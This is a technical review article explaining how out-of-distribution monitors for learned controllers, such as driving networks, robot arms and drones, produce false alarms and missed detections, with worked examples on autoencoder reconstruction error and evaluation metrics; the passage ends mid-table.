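# False alarms and missed detections in out-of-distribution monitors for learned controllers

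## What is an out-of-distribution monitor, and when is it wrong?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is software that runs beside a learned controller and raises an alarm when the controller's input looks unlike its training data. Input that resembles the training data is called *in-distribution*. A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns observations into the actions of a physical or simulated machine, such as a car, a balancing robot or a mechanical arm. It learns its behaviour from recorded examples or by trial and error, whereas older controllers follow equations or rules written by an engineer. Learned controllers tend to work well in conditions that resemble their training but can fail abruptly in others, so engineers add a monitor to let a safer behaviour take over before an unfamiliar situation causes an accident. The monitor can err by raising an alarm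 when the controller would have coped, or by raising none before a crash.

### A network that steers from a camera

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained a network to map the image from a single front-facing camera directly to a steering command. They had collected about 72 hours of human driving, with most of the road data from New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. They took ten frames a second from the stretches where the driver kept to a lane, and adjusted the network until its command for each frame was close to the driver's.

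A network trained only to copy good human driving never learns to recover from its own mistakes, so the car slowly drifts off the road. The drift comes from the *closed loop*, where each action changes the next observation. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from too far left, and the next command either corrects the error or adds to it. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images to the training data, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. Their simulator also closed the loop by redrawing every frame of a recorded drive as it would have looked from where the network's commands had put the car. On a typical road test, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

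The loop also makes "failure" harder to define. A steering network is always off by some fraction of a degree, so calling an output wrong requires choosing how large an error counts, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. For a moving machine, it makes more sense to look at *system-level failure*, a violation of the whole system's safety requirement, such as a collision. A small steering error that disappears at the next frame on a straight road can put the car in a ditch if it is repeated through a bend. In their simulator, Bojarski and colleagues reset the car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, and a rule like that can define failure for a steering network.

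### From normal data to an alarm

Most OOD monitors are built the same way, and a small example shows the whole method. Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026), in *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, wanted to detect when a four-legged robot had lost a leg. They first recorded each leg's position, velocity and two hip motor currents over 70 runs of the intact robot. They then fitted a model of normal behavior to these data, without any examples of damage.

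Their model was an *autoencoder*, a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses the input into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The space of all such codes is the *latent space*. In the robot's case, four sensor readings pass through a bottleneck of two numbers. Without a bottleneck, the network could learn to copy any input unchanged. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild normal data accurately. The hope is that it will rebuild other data badly, because training never rewarded it for rebuilding such data well.

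The score is the *reconstruction error*, usually the mean squared difference between the input and its rebuilt copy. For an input $x$ with $n$ components and a copy $\hat{x}$,

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

For a camera image, the components are pixel values. For the robot, they are the four readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the readings are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and the autoencoder returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The squared differences are 0, 0.01, 0 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.0125.

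Whether an error of 0.0125 triggers an alarm depends on the threshold. Stewart-Height and colleagues set theirs at the mean error on the training data plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the mean were 0.004 and the standard deviation 0.003, a multiple of two would give a threshold of 0.010, so 0.0125 would trigger an alarm; a multiple of three would give 0.013, and it would not. Lowering the multiple reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. The robot's designers thought it worse to overlook a missing leg than to raise a false alarm, and their results reflect that. With separate models for the two front legs, the monitor flagged 99.9% and 96.9% of the samples from the damaged robot, but also about one in six samples from the intact one.

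When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a *fallback*, a safer and usually slower behaviour. The robot's fallback would be a three-legged gait, but the team has not yet connected the detector to it. For vehicles, the usual fallbacks according to Ferreira and colleagues are a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect network, a human driver, or emergency braking.

The same method can be applied to the steering network, with images in place of sensor readings. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor that reconstructs images from a car's front camera with an autoencoder and uses the reconstruction error as a measure of confidence.

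Other monitors keep the recipe and change the score. Reviews by Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, and by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, cover four more families:

- *Distance* scores measure how far an input lies from the training examples, often after a network has reduced both to a set of features.
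- *Density* scores estimate how probable the input would be if it came from the same source as the training data.
- *Ensemble disagreement* compares the outputs of several networks trained for the same task, on the theory that they agree where the data taught them all the same thing and scatter elsewhere.
- *Transition prediction* uses a *transition model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and scores the gap between the prediction and what actually follows.

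### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Reconstruction error, distance and density all measure whether an input is unlike the training data, but a passenger in the car cares whether the controller is about to fail. The two are easy to confuse because designers often use the first as a proxy for the second. They do so because failures are rare and dangerous to collect, so they seldom have enough of them to train a monitor, whereas normal data is plentiful. Distance from the training data is a fair proxy for danger if the network is reliable near that data and unreliable far from it.

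*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the use of familiarity as a proxy for whether a model will be correct. It defines a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Scope depends on the model as well as the training data, while familiarity depends only on the data. If a second network of a different design is trained on the same images, its scope will probably differ from the first network's, but the set of familiar images will be the same. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would therefore give the same result for both networks, and that result would sometimes be wrong for one of them.

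There is also no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on what makes data out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an image classifier that labels 94% of its test photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80% when they double the brightness of the photographs and to 55% when they triple it. The photographs alone don't determine which of these steps makes them out-of-distribution, so someone has to decide.

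Crossing familiarity with safety gives four cases. The driving examples here are invented.

| | Controller, left alone, stays safe | Controller, left alone, fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A dry, well-marked highway like hundreds of others in the training data. No alarm is needed. | An ordinary bend in low sun, of a kind common in the training data, where the network steers a little too weakly in every frame and the car runs wide. A monitor of familiarity raises no alarm. |
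| **Unfamiliar input** | A street hung with festival banners. The images are strange, but the road edges are clear and the car holds its lane. A monitor of familiarity raises an alarm. | A flooded road that mirrors the sky, so that the edges disappear and the car leaves the lane. The alarm is right. |

The top-right and bottom-left cells cover familiar states that are unsafe and unfamiliar states that are safe. Guérin and colleagues call the corresponding cases for a classifier *in-distribution errors* and *model generalisation*. Closed-loop controllers produce them too. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) treats OOD detection and safety monitoring as distinct goals, citing a pole-balancing controller that can cope with unfamiliar states.

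A monitor's errors are defined by whether the controller stays safe, regardless of how unusual the input is. A *false alarm* is an alarm when the controller, left alone, would have stayed safe. A *missed detection* is a failure with no alarm before it, or with an alarm too late to act on. By this standard the alarm at the festival banners is false, even though the monitor worked as designed. Many published results instead judge a monitor by whether it detects unfamiliar inputs. The percentages for the legged robot, for instance, are based on whether a leg was missing, not whether the robot fell. Hodge and colleagues complain that some authors conflate the two standards by judging how safely a detector will operate from its accuracy at separating familiar from unfamiliar data.

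A real monitor can also be wrong because its score may not measure familiarity accurately. For example, an autoencoder can reconstruct a strange image rather well. It also has little connection to the controller it monitors. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) names this as the main criticism of SelfOracle, whose only connection to the driving network is that both were trained on the same images.

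### Counting the errors

Suppose engineers cut a long test drive into 1,000 ten-second stretches and know how each would have ended without intervention. The car would have left its lane in 20 of them. The monitor's record is as follows.

| | Controller would fail | Controller would stay safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| **No alarm** | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

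The *true positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of failures that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe stretches that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are right, is only 16 of 114, or 14%. About six of every seven alarms are false because safe stretches outnumber failures by 49 to 1. If the engineers had tested the same monitor on 500 failures and 500 safe stretches, the first two rates would have been the same, but precision would have been 89%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of failures in the test.

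The unit of counting matters just as much. The NVIDIA system processes 30 frames a second, so a monitor that judged each frame separately with a 1% false positive rate would raise a false alarm about every three seconds on average.

All these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering it raises both the true and the false positive rate or leaves them unchanged. The *AUROC* summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe cases score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

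AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, so Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when one class greatly outnumbers the other. Neither area measures whether an alarm comes in time. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions, concludes that ranking alone is not enough and that a test for deployment must fix the threshold on separate data, then measure false alarms, misses and usable lead time.

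### What each error costs

A missed detection leaves the failing controller in charge, which can lead to an accident. Each false alarm does less harm, but there are far more of them. On the robot arm in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes, and the paper lists the disruption of otherwise normal runs as a drawback of intervening. For cars, Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking can be unsafe on a highway and that handing control to a human is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction. A driver who has repeatedly taken the wheel for nothing may also be slow to take it when an alarm is real.

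*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures both false alarms and missed detections as shares of all cases. *Safety gain* is the share in which the monitor rejects an error, *residual hazard* is the share in which it lets an error through, and *availability cost* is the share in which it rejects a correct output. For the invented drive, these are 1.6%, 0.4% and 9.8%.

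Their own test used a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and judged it one image at a time, outside any closed loop. The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. A deliberately simple OOD monitor, which checked whether properties such as brightness and saturation were within the usual range, achieved a safety gain of 4.1% at an availability cost of 15.0%. This means it caught 20% of the errors and rejected 19% of the good outputs, which is hardly better than rejecting images at random.

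On images with the mildest of three levels of artificial noise, the same monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero by rejecting 99.8% of the images, including nearly all those in which the network had correctly found the runway. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice, but the crew of an aircraft with a noisy camera would have almost no runway detection while the noise lasted.

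## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the controller will fail?

An unfamiliar input makes failure more likely but not certain, and controllers also fail on familiar inputs. Even a monitor that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would therefore raise false alarms and miss failures. Nobody has such a monitor, but experimenters can imitate one because they know which inputs they altered.

### A simulated perfect detector

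Guérin and colleagues ran this experiment on image classifiers, using three standard collections of small labelled images and two networks for each. They treated a collection's own test images as familiar and paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of these sets showed things for which the network had no class, three contained the test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained test images slightly altered to provoke errors. The 27 pairings, with two networks each, gave 54 scenarios. In each scenario, the simulated detector rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one, and the team counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

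When the unfamiliar images showed unknown things, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of the errors, and every error it missed was on a familiar image. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered test images, and it also rejected many of those altered images that the network had classified correctly.

The 7% depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of familiar images and on every image of an unknown object. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 500 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on unknown objects. A detector that flags every unknown object and no familiar image misses 500 of these 10,500 errors, or about 5%. With only 100 images of unknown objects, it misses 500 of 600, or 83%. Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare in operation, so a detector could miss far more than 7% of errors there.

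Guérin and colleagues conclude that designers should build monitors to detect the network's errors. In *out-of-model-scope detection*, a monitor should flag any input that the network it monitors gets wrong, whether or not the input is familiar. The same scores can be used to detect errors or unfamiliar inputs, so the proposal mostly changes how researchers judge a monitor. That change alone affected the comparison of six existing monitors across the 54 scenarios, because the one that caught the most errors did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images.

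The proposal also changes which data should represent normal input. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which makes those images poor examples of safe input. When the team left out such images to fit a simple monitor, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed almost unchanged at 68%.

The experiment judged single images, each with one right answer, outside any closed loop, so its percentages don't apply to controllers. The argument still applies if a controller's scope is defined as the set of situations from which it stays safe without intervention. Sinha and colleagues similarly ask engineers to assess the competence of the whole robot in its feedback loop over time.

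### Unfamiliar states that stay safe

Lin and colleagues, in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, looked for this mismatch in the cart-pole, a standard control problem. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right at each time step to keep the pole upright. Their controller was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 64 units, trained by trial and error. Its inputs are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. After training, the team changed the gravity, the pole's length and the pole's mass in the simulator, so that the same push produced a different motion and the network received sequences of states that never occurred in training. They ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps at each setting.

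To score safety they used *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines inequalities with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each over a stated interval. For the cart-pole, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre at all 20 steps:

$$\varphi = \square_{[0,19]}\big(|\theta| < 12 \;\wedge\; |x| < 2.4\big).$$

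Here $\theta$ is the angle, $x$ is the cart's position, $\square$ means "always" and $\wedge$ means "and". Every STL formula also has a *robustness value*, a number that is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it. For this formula it is the smallest margin at any step:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 19} \min\big(12 - |\theta_t|,\; 2.4 - |x_t|\big).$$

If the pole never tilts more than 5 degrees and the cart never strays more than 0.9 units, the smallest margins are 7 and 1.5, so $\rho$ is 1.5. A tilt of 13 degrees would make it −1. Because $\rho$ mixes degrees with distance, it is a rough guide to how safe a run was. The pole's margin cannot affect it unless the tilt exceeds 9.6 degrees.

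The team measured familiarity as the likelihood of each run under a distribution fitted to runs from the training environment. This likelihood was highest at the training settings and dropped sharply at many other settings where the robustness value stayed high. On average, the controller performed well when the pole's mass changed, but it did worse as gravity increased and over one range of pole lengths. An alarm based on likelihood would have been right at some of these settings and false at many others. However, the runs were short, so a pole that would have toppled at step 40 counts as safe.

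In a harder test, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (*Can you trust your Agent?*, 2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, then changed the task in five ways. They ran 100 episodes in each condition and recorded a safety-critical event whenever the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

| Condition | Episodes that succeeded | Episodes with a dangerous drop |
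|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere in place of the box | 56 | 36 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Box moves at constant speed | 44 | 68 |

Three rows add up to more than 100 because some episodes had a dangerous drop and still succeeded. None of the ordinary episodes had a dangerous drop, while 198 of the 500 changed ones did, so unfamiliarity matters a great deal here. But a perfect detector that flagged all 500 changed episodes would have raised 302 of its alarms (60%) in episodes without a dangerous drop.

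### Familiar inputs on which the controller fails

The arm failed only once in 100 ordinary episodes, and that failure was harmless, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have missed no harmful failures. Other controllers fail far more often on familiar inputs. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when training and operation draw on exactly the same distribution, because a finite training set contains few examples of them.

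For robot policies that follow written instructions, *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks seen in training and 30–60% on new ones. A monitor that raised an alarm on every new task and on no familiar one would give false alarms on 30–60% of new-task runs and miss the 10–20% of familiar-task runs that fail.

In *AirPlayground*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven drone navigation policies in simulated copies of real places. One policy, ACT, reached its goal in 40.8% of flights through places where it had trained and in 29.5% of flights through new ones. The other flights through its training places all ended in a collision or outside the permitted area. A detector that perfectly recognised new places would have raised no alarm before any of those failures. A detector that scored each camera image might have done better, since even a familiar place can look unfamiliar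 from a position that no training flight passed through.

### One bad output and many small ones

Drones reach unfamiliar positions through their own mistakes, which can build up in the closed loop. Similarly, a car travelling at 20 metres a second with its heading one degree off moves about 1 cm sideways in a thirtieth of a second, which is harmless, but it is a metre off course after three seconds if nothing corrects the heading.

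The size of a single error is a poor predictor of the harm it causes. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each policy's predicted position was from the expert's after 0.2 seconds, in places where the policy had trained. A plain network trained to copy the expert was off by 0.8 cm on average, yet it reached the goal in only 21% of flights. A policy called ViNT was off by 12.8 cm and reached the goal in 38.8%. A monitor that flagged inaccurate outputs would probably have interrupted ViNT more often than the plain network, even though ViNT crashed less.

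A single large error can also cause a crash. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two simulated driving networks with similar average steering errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The steering record of the network that crashed contained one large error in a bend, so brief that it barely affected the average.

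The same unfamiliarity score can call for different responses depending on what came before it. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025), recent robot policies often recover from a brief unfamiliar spell, but several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to build up errors from which the policy can't recover. The paper's monitor therefore adds up its scores over a sliding window of recent steps. When it judged each step separately, it flagged most of the runs that went on to succeed.

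### Changes that matter to the task

If the control loop determines which errors do harm, a detector can be based on outcomes. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) give every trial a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. A change of environment is *task-relevant* if it raises the controller's expected cost, and *task-irrelevant* otherwise. During training, they compute an upper limit on the expected cost, with a statistical guarantee. After deployment, they average the cost over a few new trials and declare a shift if the average exceeds the limit by more than chance would plausibly explain.

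They compared the cost-based detector with two standard detectors on a simulated drone that uses a depth image to pick one of several pre-recorded manoeuvres. The standard detectors, *maximum softmax probability* and *MaxLogit*, treat a low score for the network's preferred manoeuvre as a sign of unfamiliar input. The cost rose as the drone came within half a metre of an obstacle. In one test, they changed the obstacle course to four randomly placed obstacles, which left the average cost almost the same as in training. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of the test sets, MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, and the cost-based detector flagged 0.1%. The standard detectors also flagged courses that were easier than the training courses.

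On a real drone, the cost-based detector did not declare a shift on courses with fewer obstacles, but it did when a fan produced wind of about 5 metres a second. Wind does not appear in the depth image, so a detector that used only the image or the network's output would have had no evidence of it.

The comparison favours the cost-based detector because cost also determines whether a detection counts as correct. When a change did raise the cost, the standard detectors responded to smaller increases than the cost-based detector did. On real courses with narrower gaps, the cost-based detector did not declare a shift within ten flights.

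The main limitation of Farid and colleagues' monitor is that it needs the costs of several completed trials. It could show an operator that a drone is unsuited to a certain building, but it can't warn that the drone is about to hit a pillar. They suggest that future versions use predicted costs, so that the robot doesn't have to fail before the monitor can detect a problem.

### Predicting the violation directly

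Lin and colleagues take a similar approach with the robustness value. Their safety monitor works in four steps:

1. A network predicts the next five states from the last five.
2. The monitor computes the robustness value of the predicted states.
3. It raises an alarm if that value is below a safety margin. The margin adapts to how far recent predictions overstated the true value.
4. It saves the cases that it predicted badly. The team later trains extra predictors on these cases, and the monitor then uses whichever predictor best matches the current states.

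Suppose a car must stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls. If the closest the predicted path comes to a wall is 0.5 metres, the robustness value is 0.2. A margin of 0.25 would trigger an alarm, and a margin of 0.1 would not.

The team tested the monitor on two simulated cars. One was small and steered along a corridor 1.5 metres wide using 21 laser distance readings. The other drove on a race track, where it had trained with one other vehicle. In both cases a violation meant coming too close to an obstacle. The table gives results for the most severe disturbances. Its last two columns are for the full monitor, which includes the extra predictors.

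| Disturbance | Violations caught without extra predictors | Violations caught with extra predictors | Alarms that were right | Average warning, out of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | 56% | 94% | 76% | 4.75 |
| Strong noise in the laser readings | 96% | 98% | 79% | 4.89 |
| Up to five other vehicles on the track | 97% | 98% | 59% | 4.93 |

The full monitor caught nearly all violations and gave almost the longest warning possible, but the team had trained its extra predictors on cases from the same kind of disturbance. The first time a car loses five laser readings, catching 56% of violations is more realistic. The monitor also still raised false alarms, which made up about two in five alarms on the crowded track.

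The monitor also receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, which a car relying on a camera does not have. Lin and colleagues compared it only with other ways of allowing for prediction error, so the results don't show how many mistakes an OOD detector would have made on the same runs.

### Does it help that OOD detection needs no failure data?

Defenders of OOD detection reply that it needs no examples of failure and can catch hazards nobody has labelled. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) makes this case for robots that learn from demonstrations. With its method, designers don't have to list every way a robot might fail. In a simulated task where one arm passes a hammer to another, the monitor's score jumped when the hammer slipped.

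Such a monitor can be built without failure data, but measuring how well it works requires some. Haider and colleagues fitted three detectors and set their thresholds using only ordinary episodes of the pick-and-place task. The detectors separated changed from unchanged conditions well, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. The team then took episodes with dangerous drops and worked out the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented each drop. Judged by whether they raised an alarm by then, the detectors had average true positive rates of only 52% to 65% and false positive rates of 81% to 85%.

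Römer and colleagues got better results without training on failures. They fitted their monitor to 10 to 50 successful runs per task, and it raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also highly uncertain. Across five robot tasks, it caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. A detector based only on the distance to clusters of familiar observations flagged 76% of successful runs. *PREFAIL* (2026), a paper on robots that lift and place objects, similarly describes existing OOD-based detectors as prone to overconfident alarms early in a run.

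Even so, Römer and colleagues chose the length of the sliding window and the type of threshold by how well each performed on the evaluation tasks, which included failures, so failure data still influenced the design. Training on failure data can also help. On new tasks, the best detector in *SAFE*, which learned from failed and successful runs, had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for detectors based on unfamiliarity.

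The claim about unlabelled hazards holds only for hazards that change what the monitor measures early enough to prevent a failure. A box 20 times as heavy as usual gives the same readings as any other until the arm tries to lift it. With these heavy boxes, Haider and colleagues' three detectors raised the alarm in time for only 10%, 13% and 43% of the preventable drops.

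## How can reconstruction error be low on an unfamiliar input?

Reconstruction error can be low on an unfamiliar input because an autoencoder is trained only to lower its error on normal data, and nothing in training keeps the error high on other inputs. A monitor that relies on this error can therefore miss unfamiliar inputs.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the standard argument for using reconstruction error as an anomaly score, which is that the short code captures patterns that normal data share, and anomalies break those patterns. This makes a high error on anomalies plausible but not certain. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for controllers trained by trial and error, warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

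### A remote point with zero error

Suppose a robot has two sensors that both measure its speed. During training it moves at 0 to 2 metres a second and the sensors always agree, so every pair of readings lies on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (2, 2). An autoencoder with a one-number code can reconstruct all the training data exactly by storing the average of the two readings and returning it twice.

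| Readings | Rebuilt copy | Reconstruction error | Distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1.4) | (1.2, 1.2) | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 | 139 |

A threshold of 0.03 would flag the slight disagreement in the second row and miss the absurd speed in the third. If the controller can tolerate a slight disagreement, the monitor has produced both a false alarm and a missed detection. The autoencoder has learned that the two readings are equal but not how large they can be. A limit on each reading would catch the absurd speed, but limits help little with camera images, because pixel values stay within a fixed range however strange the scene is.

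*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders in general have this fault. A linear autoencoder only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. Once fully trained, it is equivalent to *principal component analysis*, a statistical method that keeps the few directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest.

Suppose the data have $n$ components, with the mean already subtracted, and the method keeps $k$ directions. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix $V$. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so $V^\top V = I$, the identity matrix. The code for an input $x$ is $V^\top x$, and the rebuilt copy is

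$$\hat{x} = V V^\top x.$$

Now take any point $a$ that combines only the kept directions, so that $a = Vc$ for some list $c$ of $k$ numbers. Its copy is

$$\hat{a} = V V^\top V c = V c = a,$$

and its error is zero. To see how far $a$ can be from the data, let $p$ be the rebuilt copy of a training point $x$. The difference $x - p$ is perpendicular to all the kept directions, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

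$$\|x-a\|^2 = \|x-p\|^2 + \|p-a\|^2 \;\ge\; \|p-a\|^2.$$

The copies of the training points occupy a bounded region, but $c$ can be arbitrarily large, so $a$ can lie arbitrarily far outside that region. For any chosen distance, some point with zero error is further than that from every training point.

In the speed example, the only direction kept is the diagonal. The error measures how far a point lies from that line. The line extends forever in both directions, but the training data cover only a short piece of it.

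### Nonlinear networks

Most autoencoders are nonlinear, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. Many use *ReLU* units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Each unit is therefore linear except at the point where it switches on or off. Bouman and Heskes show that a ReLU autoencoder trained on diagonal data can find the same solution as the linear one and reconstruct distant points on the diagonal just as exactly.

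They argue that something similar happens with more complicated data. Near the data, units switch on and off as the input changes, which lets the network follow a curve. Beyond the edge of the data, the switching may stop, and the whole network then acts as a single linear map that can reconstruct distant points along certain directions. The encoder and decoder may not match perfectly there, so the error can rise slowly with distance instead of staying at zero.

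To test this, they trained small autoencoders with a one-number code on artificial two-dimensional data. With ReLU units and a single cluster of 100 points, the autoencoder reconstructed points in an area well outside the cluster almost perfectly. The error there was lower than in much of the area the training points occupied. When the training points were scattered around a curve, the areas of low error outside the data were even larger.

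Reconstruction error can also be low between clusters of training data. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder on two separate patches of points and found that it reconstructed some points in the gap better than some training points. They attribute this to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder. The decoder's output changes gradually as the code changes, so the outputs form an unbroken curve. The curve has to cross the gap to reach both patches, and the autoencoder can reconstruct points near where it crosses.

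Sigmoid units are less prone to the first problem. Their output levels off for very large and very small inputs, so the network cannot extend a straight line forever. In Bouman and Heskes's tests, a sigmoid autoencoder fitted a single cluster well and did not reconstruct remote points. With two clusters, however, the error in a band between them was lower than for many normal points. Sigmoid units are also hard to train in deep networks, which limits their use.

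Machines have distinct operating modes, so their data often form clusters. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a chemical plant with three modes, each making the same two products in a different proportion. They trained one autoencoder on all three modes and a separate one on each mode. In the hardest test, the plant switched without notice from equal amounts of the two products to mostly one of them. The pooled autoencoder detected the change in only 2 of 9 runs, while the one trained on the original mode detected it in all 9.

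Islam and Carden suggest that the pooled autoencoder had learned a continuous region of acceptable states connecting the modes. But the new mode was also in its training data, so its error should be low after the switch. The state was familiar but wrong for the product the plant was supposed to be making. Using a separate autoencoder for each mode solves this problem only if the monitor can determine which mode the machine should be in.

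### Constructed anomalies among handwritten digits

Bouman and Heskes looked for the same faults in an autoencoder for images. They trained it only on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Its code had two numbers, so they could plot the latent space in two dimensions. For each point on a grid of codes, they decoded the code into an image, passed that image back through the autoencoder and measured the error.

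Away from the training codes, they found an area of very low error. An image from this area had some features of the training digits but didn't look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. Any threshold that accepted even one training image would therefore have accepted this anomaly. A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, rebuilt a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a training minimum of 1.61. (The pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so these errors are presumably totals over the whole image, not means per pixel.)

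The comparison favours the constructed images because the decoder produced them, so they lack the details in real handwriting that it can't reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies very well, but it doesn't measure how often a camera would capture one.

Some of the well-rebuilt images were not anomalies. At the edge of the area for the digit 1, where training examples were few, the decoder drew 1s with an unusual slant. An autoencoder that rebuilds these has generalised usefully, and a monitor that flagged them would probably raise false alarms.

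The fault appeared in only some autoencoders, depending on which digits counted as normal and on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. Sometimes an area that the autoencoder rebuilt well disappeared after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and came back after the next. Two autoencoders with the same design and data can therefore miss different anomalies, and a designer who tests them only on normal data may not notice the difference.

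### Competing explanations

One popular explanation is the *identity shortcut*, in which the autoencoder learns to copy whatever it receives. You, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, observed behaviour that fits this explanation. They used photographs of normal objects from 15 industrial categories and trained three kinds of network to rebuild features that another network had extracted from the photographs, rather than the pixels. The error on normal examples fell throughout training, but defect detection peaked and then dropped sharply. When they trained a separate network for each category, detection kept improving as the error fell. They conclude that copying is an easier solution than learning 15 kinds of object at once.

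"A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection" also shows how a simple layer could learn to copy its input. If the layer has as many outputs as inputs, training can push its weights towards the identity matrix, which returns any input unchanged. The paper's design makes copying harder by adding noise and by hiding each part of the image and its neighbours from the calculation that rebuilds that part. The design reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.881 for the next-best method.

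In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) object that a narrow bottleneck rules out the shortcut. They prove that an autoencoder can't copy every input if the code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layer before it. The two results are compatible, because the layer that You and colleagues analyse has no bottleneck.

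However, an autoencoder can miss an anomaly even if it cannot copy every input. In the speed example, the autoencoder cannot copy (1, 1.4) because of its bottleneck, but it still copies (100, 100). The digit experiments show the same problem with a code of only two numbers. Cai and colleagues themselves found that autoencoders with narrow bottlenecks still partly rebuild abnormal areas. *BoRAD* (2026) treats the shortcut as an unsolved problem and argues that compression alone does not remove it.

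The size of the code still matters a great deal. Cai and colleagues varied it on several collections of medical scans, with these AUROCs for two of them:

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
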